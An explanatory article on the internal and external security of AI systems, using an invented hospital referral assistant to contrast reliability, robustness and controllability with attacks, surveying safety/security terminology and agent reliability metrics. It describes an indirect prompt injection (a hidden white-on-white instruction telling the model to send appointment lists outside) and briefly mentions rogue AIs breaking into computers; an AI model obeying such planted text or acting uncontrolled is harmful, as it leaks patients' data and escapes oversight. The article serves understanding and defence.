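# Internal and external security of AI systems: robustness, controllability and protection against outside attack

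## What is meant by the internal and external security of an AI system

The internal security of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is its reliability, robustness and controllability throughout its life, leaving attacks aside. Its external security is its protection against people who try to manipulate or disable it, or to steal it or its data. Governments and standards bodies write rules for both, mostly under other names such as safety, trustworthiness or cybersecurity, and some documents sometimes use "security" for what others call "safety".

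In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI assistant to handle referral letters from family doctors. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) picks out the patient's name, the complaint and the urgency. The assistant then books an appointment in the hospital calendar and messages the patient.

Much can go wrong here without anyone intending harm. Suppose one practice switches to a letter template that shows urgency as a code in the header. The developers worked only with letters that stated urgency in words, so the assistant books a patient with a suspected tumour into a routine slot eight weeks away. Or suppose the assistant makes three hundred bookings for a clinic that closed last month. A clerk notices within minutes, but it is two in the morning and only the supplier's engineers can pause the assistant, so the messages go out.

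An attacker could send a letter as a file that contains an instruction in white type on a white background. The clerks don't see this line, but the model receives it with the rest of the text and may follow the instruction, which is to send the week's appointment list to an outside address. This is called indirect prompt injection. An attacker might also copy the patient records or the model itself, or send so many junk letters that the service stops working.

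The misread template and the runaway bookings are failures of internal security, which has three components. Reliability is the probability that the system does what is required, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of tasks. A system that makes a wrong booking for one ordinary letter in fifty has a reliability problem. Robustness is the degree to which the system keeps performing when inputs or conditions differ from those it was built for, as it failed to do with the new template. Controllability is the ability of authorised people to direct, correct and stop the system in time to prevent harm, which the clerk at two in the morning could not do.

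The hidden instruction, the theft and the flood of junk belong to external security because each involves an attacker. That attacker may work inside the organization. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a course text, describes cybersecurity as protection from deliberate interference by "external actors", yet its first example is a disgruntled employee who wants to leak trade secrets. A hospital clerk who sells patient data is also a problem of external security. Other authors distinguish internal from external security by the source of the failure or the direction of the harm.

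Defending against attackers does require different tools, though. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate this with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob recomputes it to check for changes. The checksum is worthless against an eavesdropper, Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold. Similarly, the hospital can estimate how often the assistant errs by chance by testing it on a thousand past letters. That test gives hardly any idea of what happens with a letter that someone wrote in order to break it.

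Internal security also does not guarantee external security, or vice versa. Lin and colleagues mention a medical AI that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of its biases, and a self-driving car that is safe in normal traffic but vulnerable to remote hacking.

### The parts of a system and its life cycle

The hospital's AI system includes much more than a model, and each part can fail with or without an attacker. The model weights in the table below are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model.

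| Part | In the hospital | A failure with no attacker | A failure through an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Past letters and the bookings that clerks made from them | The set contains few letters from eye clinics, and results there are poor | Someone slips false letters into the training set |
| Training code | The programs that turn the data into a model | A bug drops the second page of every letter | A doctored software library plants a hidden trigger |
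| Weights | A large file on the supplier's servers | A new version does worse on handwritten notes | A contractor copies the file |
| Surrounding software | Text recognition, filters, the clerks' screen | Text recognition confuses 1 and 7 in dates | Junk uploads bring the service down |
| Connected tools | The calendar and the messaging service | The calendar changes its date format | A hidden instruction in a letter sets off a message with patient data |
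| Operators | Clerks, administrators, the supplier's engineers | Nobody on the night shift knows how to pause the assistant | A caller poses as the supplier and obtains a password |

Other authors divide the system slightly differently. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security*, list data, framework, algorithm, model and operation, and argue that a weakness in any one of them is enough to cause a security problem. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, also includes computing power and the people who build the system among the things to protect.

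The system also changes over its life cycle, which runs from design and data collection through training, testing, deployment and updating to retirement. RAND groups this into four stages (design, develop, deploy, operate) and marks which safeguards belong to each. Control over who may log in belongs to all four, while monitoring of the running system belongs only to deployment and operation. Decommissioning appears under both design and operation, presumably because it has to be planned early. That planning would matter in the hospital, because a discarded assistant leaves behind logs full of patients' letters and a weights file that may retain fragments of its training data.

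A fault often enters at one stage and appears at another. The problem with the new template appeared during operation, but it came from a narrow collection of letters years earlier. A false letter in the training set can likewise go unnoticed until the assistant is in use. The Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow argues for early attention to security in its policy brief *Как повысить безопасность разработки и использования ИИ?* (2024) (roughly, "How to make the development and use of AI more secure"). HSE surveyed 2,500 organisations at the end of 2023. More than 23% of those that use AI products saw a need for stricter cybersecurity requirements, but only 8.6% of respondents mentioned similar requirements for AI development. HSE warns that weak interest at the development stage can have serious consequences, since protection is needed at every stage.

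### The basic vocabulary of security

Four terms from computer security recur in almost all writing about attacks on AI. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see or copy secret information, such as the patients' letters or the model's weights. Integrity means that nobody alters the data, the model or its outputs without authority. Availability means that the service stays up when people need it. A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what access and knowledge they have.

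Confidentiality, integrity and availability overlap in practice. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), an article on attacks against neural networks, gives the example of a confidentiality attack that uncovers the training data behind a system for medical prognoses. According to the article, the prevalent attacks on availability result from a large-scale violation of the integrity of the system's outputs. In a hospital, for example, an attacker who spoils enough of an AI assistant's bookings can make it unavailable without crashing it, because the staff will switch it off themselves.

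Lin and colleagues break an attack down further into an asset (something of value), an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary do so. In the example of the white-on-white letter, the asset is the appointment list and the adversary is whoever wrote the line. The vulnerability is that the model receives the hospital's instructions and strangers' letters as one stream of words and has no reliable way to separate them.

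How worrying this is depends on the threat model. The attacker may be someone who posts a letter, has no password and knows only that software will process it, or a contractor at the supplier who has the weights on a laptop. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance by Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), describes the two extremes. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data, and can calculate directly which small change to an input will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the adversary cannot see inside the model and must either query it and study its outputs, or test attacks on other models and hope they transfer. Jiang and colleagues consider black-box attacks closer to real conditions, though white-box attacks are more powerful.

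Because internal security involves no attacker, a description of the conditions under which the system has to work replaces the threat model. For the hospital, this description covers the letter formats and languages, the number of letters a day, and who is on duty to step in.

### One word for safety and security

Neither "internal security" nor "external security" is a standard English term for a property of AI systems. To most English speakers, "internal security" suggests domestic policing. English-language authors more often use "safety" for freedom from unintended harm and "security" for protection against deliberate attack, as Lin and colleagues recommend.

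Many languages have no ready way to separate safety from security. Chinese *anquan* (安全), Russian *bezopasnost* (безопасность) and German *Sicherheit* each cover both, so a translator into English has to choose one, and readers may mistake that choice for a claim about the subject when it is only a requirement of English.

TC260, China's national standards committee for information security, published the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University released an English translation the next year. A translator's note explains that 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", that "security" fits most of the paper better, and that the translation defaults to "security" in debatable cases. English readers therefore cannot infer from the word "security" alone that a passage is about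 attackers. The term often covers both meanings, since the paper's definition of AI security includes accidents as well as attacks and intrusions, and its aim is to keep the system in stable and reliable operation. The translation switches to "personal safety" where a car or a medical device might injure someone, and the causes listed there include both flaws and malicious attacks.

In 2024 the same committee, TC260, issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The Chinese titles of both documents use the word *anquan*, so the change from "security" to "safety" in the English titles does not by itself show that the committee changed its focus.

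Translation from English into Chinese also loses the difference between "safety" and "security". The British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), with American and other partner agencies, issued guidelines for "secure" AI development, and the Chinese edition, NCSC's *安全AI系统开发指南* (2024), translates "secure" as *anquan* (安全). Google's *安全*, a Chinese page for software developers, uses the same word for "safety" and defines it to cover both intentional and unintentional harm. A Chinese reader could reasonably think the guidelines and the Google page are about the same subject.

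Sometimes the English is misleading. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019), a translation of another Chinese white paper, describes people's long-standing concern about the "security issues" of AI and gives Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics from 1942 as the earliest example. Those fictional rules are meant chiefly to stop robots from harming people, not to guard against hackers, so "safety" would have been the natural word. *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines* (Wu, Wang and Shi, 2026), written in English by Chinese scholars, avoids the choice by using both words together, "security and safety", or SS for short.

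Russian, much like Chinese, uses one word, *bezopasnost*, for both safety and security. HSE's brief has the word in its title and is mostly about poisoned training data, firewalls and malicious code, but under the same heading it reports a July 2024 law that requires participants in Russia's experimental legal regimes to carry liability insurance for harm that AI technologies do to life, health and property. Writers who mean only the protection of information can add an adjective. The Bank of Russia's *Методические рекомендации Банка России по обеспечению информационной безопасности* does this, addressing the part of a general principle of "security, reliability and efficiency" for AI in finance that concerns *information* security.

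German engineers also use compounds, *funktionale Sicherheit* (functional safety) and *IT-Sicherheit* (IT security). *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, puts both under the heading "Safety and Security" but distinguishes functional safety, which protects the outside world when the application fails, from IT security, which protects the application from its environment. French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but they do not correspond consistently to the English pair. In aviation, *sécurité* refers to preventing accidents and *sûreté* to protection against hijackers and bombs, but in nuclear power *sûreté* refers to preventing accidents.

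English usage is less tidy than this comparison suggests. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the term "safety" in AI has spread well beyond its meaning in safety science, both to less severe harms and to new kinds of harm. Lin and colleagues point to a prominent case, the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which counts preventing malicious use as part of safety.

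The distinction between "internal" and "external" security does not seem to come from any one law, standard or author, and the closest published terms mean other things. Gu and colleagues use "AI intrinsic security", seen "from the internal perspective", to mean any weakness within an AI system, including those that attackers exploit, as opposed to the use of AI to defend networks. The "external influence aspect" in *AI Security Map* (2025) concerns effects on people and society.

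Jiang and colleagues come closest to this distinction, with "intrinsic security" for a system's internal reliability and "derivative security" for external harms in the real world. Under the definitions at the start of this section, the hospital's letter with the hidden line and its leak of patients' data are both failures of external security. Jiang and colleagues would instead class the letter as an intrinsic problem, because susceptibility to manipulated inputs is a weakness in the model, and the leak as a derivative one, because the people it hurts are outside the system.

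## Where the line is drawn: source of the failure, intent, or direction of harm

Whether the hospital's letter with the hidden instruction is an internal or an external problem depends on which distinction the two words are meant to draw. Authors use at least three criteria, often without saying which. The first is the source of the failure, or whether its cause lies inside or outside the system. The second is intent, or whether anyone wants the harm to happen. The third is direction, or whether harm runs from the system to the world or from the world to the system. A foreign hacker who wipes the booking database is external by all three, and cases like this make it easy to switch criteria without noticing. A supplier's programmer with a grudge and a flood in the server room are harder to classify.

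### Where the cause arises

The most literal reading of "internal" and "external" is that they refer to the source of the failure. The French summary of *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, an essay collection by Bieder and Pettersen Gould, explains that the English word "safety" refers to risks intrinsic to hazardous industries and "security" to threats from outside.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) developed the idea in much more detail, to give engineers who worry about breakdowns and engineers who worry about attacks a common vocabulary. It defines a fault as a cause, an error as the wrong state that the fault produces inside the system, and a failure as the event in which users do not receive correct service. In the hospital, the fault might be a line of code that drops the second page of a letter. It lies dormant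 as long as every letter fits on one page. When a longer letter arrives, the assistant stores an incomplete text, which is the error. The failure occurs if the word "urgent" was on page two and the patient gets a routine appointment as a result.

A fault can lie inside or outside the system's boundary. External faults include attacks, but also unintended events such as cosmic rays, power surges, noise on an input line or an operator's wrong setting. By this criterion, the practice's switch to a new letter template would count as an external cause, although there was no attacker.

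But the boundary can move. A change in the date format of the hospital's calendar is external if "the system" means only the language model, and internal if the system includes the calendar. Avižienis and colleagues admit that uncertain boundaries make these concepts surprisingly hard to define. Their definitions have to fit anything from a single logic gate to a network with its human operators.

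An external fault also rarely does damage by itself. Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system, and they hold that it must exist before the external fault can cause an error. A successful attack therefore has one cause inside the system and one outside. When Jiang and colleagues call the letter attack intrinsic, they are referring to the cause inside the model. Accidents also have causes on both sides. Avižienis and colleagues note that a break-in closely resembles radiation that gets through because shielding is missing. Classifying faults by source groups break-ins with radiation, which is little help to an engineer who has to choose between better passwords and better shielding.

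Perhaps for that reason, source is only one of eight viewpoints in the classification. The others are whether the fault arose in development or in use, whether nature or a person caused it, whether it affects hardware or software, whether it was malicious, whether it was deliberate, whether it came from accident or incompetence, and whether it is permanent or temporary. Each viewpoint has two values, which would allow 256 combinations. Many make no sense, for example because a natural fault such as a cosmic ray strike can't be malicious, and the classification includes 31 likely ones.

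One of their examples is an exploit, a script that breaks in through a flaw in a program, such as a failure to check the limits of a piece of memory. That flaw is an internal, human-made fault introduced during development, and it is neither malicious nor deliberate. The script is an external, human-made fault that arises during use, and it is malicious. A single break-in therefore needs two entries in the taxonomy, which differ in both malice and source.

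### Whether anyone means harm

Lin and colleagues draw the line at intent, illustrating it with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message m. Anyone can compute the checksum S = CRC(m), a cyclic redundancy check, so an attacker, Eve, can alter the message and attach a matching checksum. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), because Eve cannot produce the correct S for an altered message without the secret key k.

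Now suppose that Alice wrote "pay 100" and that "pay 900" comes out at the other end. Noise and Eve can do exactly the same damage at the same point on the line. The source and the direction are identical and only the intent differs, yet the checksum is enough in one case and useless in the other. (The authentication code happens to catch noise as well. It does nothing to hide the message, for which Alice needs encryption.)

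ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, draws the same line in an official definition, *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle*. It defines the cybersecurity of an AI system as the study of the system's vulnerabilities and their remedies, with the aim of guaranteeing confidentiality, integrity and availability in the face of an attacker. The vulnerabilities may lie in a single component, in the architecture, or in the system's connections to an organisation's other computers. The definition excludes wrong answers and hallucinations (fluent but false statements by a model). ANSSI assigns these to *sûreté de fonctionnement*, roughly "dependability", and adds the English word "safety" in brackets.

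The definition also marks out the agency's own workload, and ANSSI says that it will deal with dependability only where it affects cybersecurity indirectly. It gives three examples:

- An organisation uses a model to rate how sensitive its office documents are. The model gets some ratings wrong, those documents receive the wrong protection, and their confidentiality may suffer.
- A coding assistant writes a program with a hole in it. Developers put the program into service, and an attacker later exploits the hole.
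- A model turns requests in everyday language into rules for a firewall, the filter between a network and the outside. The rules come out too lax, and an attacker gets in.

With the coding assistant and the firewall, the model's mistake and the attack are separate events, possibly months apart, so ANSSI can classify the mistake as a dependability problem and the attack as a cybersecurity problem. The document example is harder to classify because it requires no attacker. An employee may simply open a salary list that the system wrongly offers to everyone. Confidentiality, integrity and availability can all fail by accident, so they cannot define security unless the definition also includes an attacker, as ANSSI's does.

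People often do harmful things on purpose without wishing anyone harm, so Avižienis and colleagues distinguish malice from deliberateness. Their examples of deliberate but non-malicious faults include design compromises made to save money and operators breaking a rule to cope with an unforeseen situation. If the hospital's supplier leaves the pause button off the clerks' screen because it costs extra, the decision is deliberate but not malicious, and the runaway bookings are still a failure of internal security.

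It seems more useful to ask whether someone chose an input to make the system misbehave than whether they acted with malice. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) describes a grey area of casual users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and gives the 2016 failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. A teenager who tries to make a hospital's AI assistant swear has no plan to hurt a patient, but the hospital needs much the same defence against him as against a criminal.

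### Which way the harm runs

One way to separate safety from security is by the direction of harm. Safety means the system does not harm its environment, and security means the environment does not harm the system. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, takes this distinction from Bloomfield and Rushby. Zhao wants Chinese engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and use a different word, *anbao* (安保), for security. The German *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* separates functional safety from IT security in the same way, and Qi and colleagues describe the traditional aims of the two fields in similar terms.

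This criterion reverses the everyday sense of the labels. Internal security, for which the nearest English word is "safety", concerns harm to people outside the system, such as pedestrians and patients, while external security, for which the nearest word is "security", concerns harm to the data, the model and the service. A reader who takes "external security" to mean the security of whatever is outside the system will therefore confuse the two. Some papers do use "external" in that sense, including *AI Security Map* in its "external influence aspect".

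The direction of harm works well as a criterion as long as the harm goes in only one direction. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) looks for such cases, though it starts by defining safety as freedom from accident or loss and security as freedom from adversarial failure, which is a distinction based on intent. It claims that a leak of personal data has no direct safety element, and that a connected device that hurts someone through a physical fault unrelated to its software has no security element. The paper includes accidental leaks in the first claim, but by its own definition these should be a safety matter, so it seems to be using the kind of harm as a further criterion.

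An attack on a system often goes on to harm people, though. In Zhao's examples, a cyberattack disables a train's brakes or makes a medical device give the wrong dose. The harm runs first from the world into the system, then from the system to a passenger or patient. Qi and colleagues classify the origin of such a chain as a security failure and the later harm as a safety issue. They can therefore treat a broken safeguard as a security failure even when little harm follows.

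Safety features can also help attackers. Zhao's examples are remote diagnostic interfaces, emergency maintenance passwords and links for software updates. In the hospital, a pause button for the night clerk would have stopped the runaway bookings, but anyone who stole the clerk's password could use the button to shut the service down.

Zhao concedes that the formula is not a complete definition, because the direction of harm alone does not distinguish a flood in the server room from a hacker. In both cases the environment harms the system, but nobody would call in a security specialist to deal with a flood.

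### Two axes and four dimensions

Intent and direction vary independently, so a single line cannot represent both. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) addresses this problem for critical infrastructure, where engineers from several disciplines have to work together. It reviews existing definitions of safety and security and builds a framework on their differences. The framework is named after its two axes, system/environment and malicious/accidental. The axes give four combinations for the hospital.

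| | Accidental | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| **The system harms its environment** | The assistant gives a patient with a suspected tumour a routine slot | An engineer makes the assistant send patients to a fake payment page |
| **The environment harms the system** | A flood destroys the server | A stranger wipes the booking database |

Most authors would call the misjudged tumour a safety problem and the wiped database a security problem. Authors disagree about the flood and the fake payment page, because one axis makes each a safety problem and the other makes it a security problem. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet used the framework to compare definitions from power grids, nuclear power generation and telecommunications, and found both inconsistencies and overlaps. They argue that clearing up such ambiguities early in a design saves time and makes it less likely that a risk is left unaddressed.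 For instance, a flood can be missed by both teams if the safety team is thinking about patients and the security team about hackers.

The definitions of internal and external security given above follow only the columns of the table, which leaves one gap. A fraudster who uses a sound assistant of his own to deceive patients has malicious intent, but he doesn't manipulate, disable or steal anyone's system.

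Qi and colleagues compare safety and security along four dimensions: objective of protection, threat model, problem framing, and governance and liability. The objective corresponds to direction of harm and the threat model to intent, both of which SEMA also covers. The other two dimensions concern how people apply the distinction. Problem framing is about method, since safety engineers mostly estimate how often things go wrong, while security engineers look for the worst an opponent could do.

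Governance and liability concern who does the work and who pays. In aviation, one set of people enforces technical standards and operating procedures, while another screens passengers and reinforces cockpit doors. Research funding is divided similarly. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excludes research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the US defence research agency, has supported such research through its own programme.

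Qi and colleagues also show how security can be neglected when a rule covers only safety. American makers of medical devices already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that they also considered cybersecurity, and legislation made this a requirement in 2022. Qi and colleagues see similar neglect among AI developers. In a 2023 technical report on a language model, they counted 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security". A word count is crude evidence, and weaker than the medical device example, because a developer may test a model against attackers and file the results under "safety".

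An attacker's involvement can also affect whether a company is liable. An American court might hold a company liable if it installs no safeguards and its model causes harm. But if the company followed best practice and a user bypassed the safeguards, Qi and colleagues think the user's act could break the causal link between the company and the harm. They call this area of law murky, and industry has no settled best practice against such attacks that a court could use to judge the company.

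### Internal and external risk in Chinese research

Chinese researchers have come closest to using "internal" and "external" as a pair. The computer scientist Fang Binxing co-authored two of the relevant works. One, by Gu and colleagues, covers only the intrinsic side, while the other, *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers both. Its Chinese text pairs *neisheng anquan* (内生安全, roughly "endogenous security") with *yingyong anquan* (应用安全, "application security"). The English abstract translates these as "internal safety" and "application security", while the overview diagram labels the two groups 内部安全风险 and 外部安全风险 (internal and external security risks). China's official governance framework has a similar division.

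Jia and colleagues attribute risk to the model's internal complexity and to external interaction. Internal risk arises because training and later adjustment produce unwanted by-products such as hallucinations and bias, without anybody provoking them. External risk arises when people use prompts and programming interfaces to trigger, exploit or amplify the model's weaknesses. Jia and colleagues compare the internal side to a person's constitution and the external side to the immune system. In this scheme, a model that reveals someone's medical record in an ordinary answer has an internal problem. If an attacker reconstructs the same record by querying the model, the problem is external and belongs to application security.

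Jia and colleagues at first seem to divide risks by source, but their criterion changes later in the paper. When they introduce application security, they include malicious exploitation, mistaken use and changes in the environment. When they later sort actual cases, they require a clear intention to attack. The hospital's new letter template would be an external risk under the earlier wording, as a change in the environment, but not under the later wording, because nobody attacked anything.

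The paper's figures are based on the later wording. Jia and colleagues collected cases from research papers, an incident database and other public reports. Six language models filled in a standard card for each case, and human experts reviewed the cards on which the models disagreed. Of the 523 cases that passed the quality check, 255 counted as internal security, because the model had produced the problem on its own, and 268 as application security, because an outsider had triggered it on purpose.

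The even split does not show how common the two kinds are in practice, since researchers and database editors decide what to publish. In a trial on 100 cases, agreement between labels (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement) rose from 0.74 with human labelling alone to 0.89 with the combined method. That is a good result for consistency, but labellers can agree perfectly on a rule that puts the line in an odd place. For example, Jia and colleagues also list users who generate material that infringes copyright under application security, even though such users may leave the model intact.

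### Four plain cases

Even simple cases show how the criteria differ. In the table, the dirt is on a self-driving car's camera, and the other three cases concern the hospital's assistant.

| Case | Source: where does the cause arise? | Intent: does anyone mean harm? | Direction: which way does the harm run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on a sensor | Outside | No | Into the system, then out to a pedestrian if the car fails to see one |
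| A coding error | Inside | No | Out to the patient |
| A stolen weight file | Outside, if the system is the computer; inside, if it is the company and the thief works there | Yes | Into the system |
| Sabotage by an employee | Inside during development, outside during use | Yes | Into the system, then out to patients |

Classifying failures by source gives the strangest result for malicious employees. In the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, a logic bomb (hidden code that does damage at a set time or on a set condition) planted by a programmer is a development fault, and therefore internal. An administrator who exceeds his rights while the system is running commits an intrusion attempt, which is external even though he works in the building. The same employee can therefore count as an internal source of failure before the system goes into service and an external one afterwards. Lin and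 colleagues, who classify by intent, count malicious insiders as adversaries.

The direction of harm is little better as a dividing line. Dirt, theft and sabotage all begin with something happening to the system, and the direction one assigns to the harm depends on how far one traces the consequences.

Intent separates the four cases best. The dirt and the coding error are accidental, while the theft and the sabotage are deliberate, and the two groups need different remedies. A lens washer or a second sensor deals with dirt, and ordinary testing finds many coding errors. These measures don't stop theft, so the supplier also needs to restrict and record access to the weights. It can guard against sabotage by requiring a second engineer to approve every change. This rule also catches honest mistakes, but only a saboteur will deliberately choose a careless colleague to approve the change.

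Intent is hard to use as a dividing line because nobody can tell from the damage whether it was deliberate. A self-driving car's camera sends the same picture whether mud splashed onto it or someone smeared it there, and a bad line of code looks the same whether the programmer wrote it by mistake or on purpose. An investigation may take weeks, and the car has to stop whatever the cause. Engineers can instead consider intent in advance, by working out for each weakness what is likely to happen by chance and what someone could make happen on purpose.

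The meaning of intent is also less clear when the intruder is a machine. Avižienis and colleagues include systems, such as malicious software, among possible intruders, but a person has normally written or released such software. Qi and colleagues place "uncontrolled rogue AIs" under safety. If an AI system broke into another organisation's computers without anyone telling it to, the victim would have a security problem, and the system's owner would have lost control of it.

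## Reliability and robustness when nobody is attacking

Suppose the hospital's assistant processed 1,000 referral letters last month and booked 980 of them correctly, an accuracy of 98%. That figure doesn't show whether the assistant would get the same letters right on a second reading (reliability) or how it would handle letters from a practice that has changed its template (robustness).

### Three definitions

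*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definitions of all three terms from an international specification. Accuracy is how close results come to the true values, or to values accepted as true. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance "under a variety of circumstances". NIST notes that accuracy and robustness can be in tension. For example, developers who tune the assistant closely to the usual template may gain a little accuracy on that template but lose more on every other one.

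ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is the joint AI vocabulary of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. It defines reliability as "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". ISO/IEC's *Information Technology* (2024), a draft outline for a standard on measuring reliability, repeats this definition. Behaviour must therefore be both consistent and intended. An assistant that gives every tumour patient a routine slot is consistent, but it isn't reliable, because nobody intended that. One of the outline's examples of a reliability failure is an AI agent that schedules client meetings and sometimes proposes overlapping ones.

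ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) uses stricter wording for robustness than NIST does, "under any circumstances". No real system can meet that, so a tester has to state a range of circumstances. In the second part, ISO/IEC (2023) calls robustness inseparable from the domain in which a neural network operates, and asks developers to describe that domain through clearly defined attributes. For the hospital, these might be template, language, length and scan quality. ISO/IEC also notes there that robustness is one component of reliability in another standard, ISO/IEC 25059, so the two terms do not always refer to separate properties.

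Engineers measure reliability as the probability R(t) = P(T > t), where T is the time until the first failure and t is the period that matters to the user. For work that comes in separate tasks, they count tasks instead of hours. If the assistant gets each letter right with probability 0.98, and errors are independent, the probability of handling twenty letters in a day without a mistake is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so about one such day in three has at least one wrong booking.

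This number can be very poor even after much testing. In another example from the ISO/IEC outline, a bank's software supplier built a business-rule engine into a product after extensive tests. The probability that the engine would run for one hour without failure turned out to be 10^-8, which at a constant failure rate means about 18 failures an hour. The developers then aimed for an 85% probability of running for 24 hours without failure, and found 45 more potential failures that they had to fix. The outline gives no data for the case, so it is best read as an illustration.

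Average-case robustness is the expected loss over a stated range of conditions:

E_{c ~ D} [ E_{(x, y) ~ P_c} [ L(f(x), y) ] ]

Here f is the system, x is an input such as a letter, and y is the correct booking. The loss L measures how bad it is to output f(x) when y was right. In the simplest case it is 0 for a correct booking and 1 for a wrong one. A condition, such as a template, is written c, and P_c describes which letters arrive under that condition. D gives each condition a weight, normally its share of real use, and E means "average over". The inner average is the error rate under one condition, and the outer average combines these rates across conditions. A lower result means a more robust system.

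With invented figures for the hospital, the calculation looks like this:

| Condition | Share of letters | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual template | 80% | 2% | 1.6 points |
| New template | 15% | 10% | 1.5 points |
| Photographed handwriting | 5% | 40% | 2.0 points |
| All letters | 100% | | 5.1% |

If more practices adopt the new template, so that it makes up half of all letters and the usual one 45%, the result rises to 7.9%, although nobody has touched the assistant. (Against an attacker, the worst condition matters more than the average.)

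In the best-known early test of this kind, from 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich damaged photographs with fifteen kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, each at five strengths, and averaged the error rates of image classifiers over all of them. Language-model agents create a further problem because they use tools such as a calendar to carry out jobs with many steps, whereas an image classifier gives one answer per picture.

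### Small errors over many steps

When a consultant falls ill, the assistant may have to move a hundred appointments, each into a slot freed by the previous move. If it has an independent 99% chance of getting each move right, its chance of completing the whole job is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To raise that to 90%, it would need a 99.9% chance of getting each move right.

Errors are rarely independent, because one odd calendar entry can cause errors in many moves. If half of these jobs are easy, with 99.9% of moves right, and half are hard, with 98.1% right, the average is still 99%, but the easy jobs succeed 90% of the time and the hard ones 15%, or 53% overall. Clustered errors leave more jobs free of errors, but they also make a second attempt less useful, because a hard job will still be hard the next day.

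Repairing errors makes a bigger difference. If a check after each move catches nine errors in ten and the assistant undoes them, only 0.1% of moves leave a lasting error, and the job succeeds about 90% of the time. This works only for errors the assistant can undo. It can cancel a booking, but it can't take back a message that has already sent a patient to the wrong hospital. A second copy of the same model is also a poor checker, since it may miss the same errors as the first. Without repair, the damage can grow. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor error early in an agent's work can cascade into actions with serious consequences.

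### How consistently agents repeat a success

Researchers measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds independently with probability p each time, these are 1 − (1 − p)^k and p^k. With p = 0.8 and k = 8, the first is over 99.9% and the second is about 17%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can try several drafts and keep the one that works, but a hospital that uses an agent to book appointments needs pass^k, because the agent has only one attempt per patient and every booking must be right.

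Estimates of pass^k from a few runs are unreliable. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials and reports a pass^8 of 2.2%, far below the 17% obtained by raising the 80% success rate to the eighth power. Its formula counts the 45 ways to pick eight of the ten trials, only one of which contains only successes. This method is right on average over many batches of ten trials but can be far off for a single batch, so *AgentWorld* is too pessimistic when it presents 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. Many papers have less data than this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran each of 500 tasks ten times, criticises the common practice of reporting a success rate from a single run.

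*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates customer service with refunds and booking changes. Each agent attempted each task five times. An agent's consistency score on a task was (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, so five successes or none give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04.

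Consistency was low for all models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. A combined reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Many models remained sensitive to rewording of the instructions.

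However, the consistency score can fall when an agent improves. If an agent used to fail a task every time and now solves it three times out of five, its score drops from 1 to 0.04. Some of the lack of progress may therefore come from agents that have begun to solve harder tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one set of surrounding software for each.

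METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, relates an AI agent's success to the length of the task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs.

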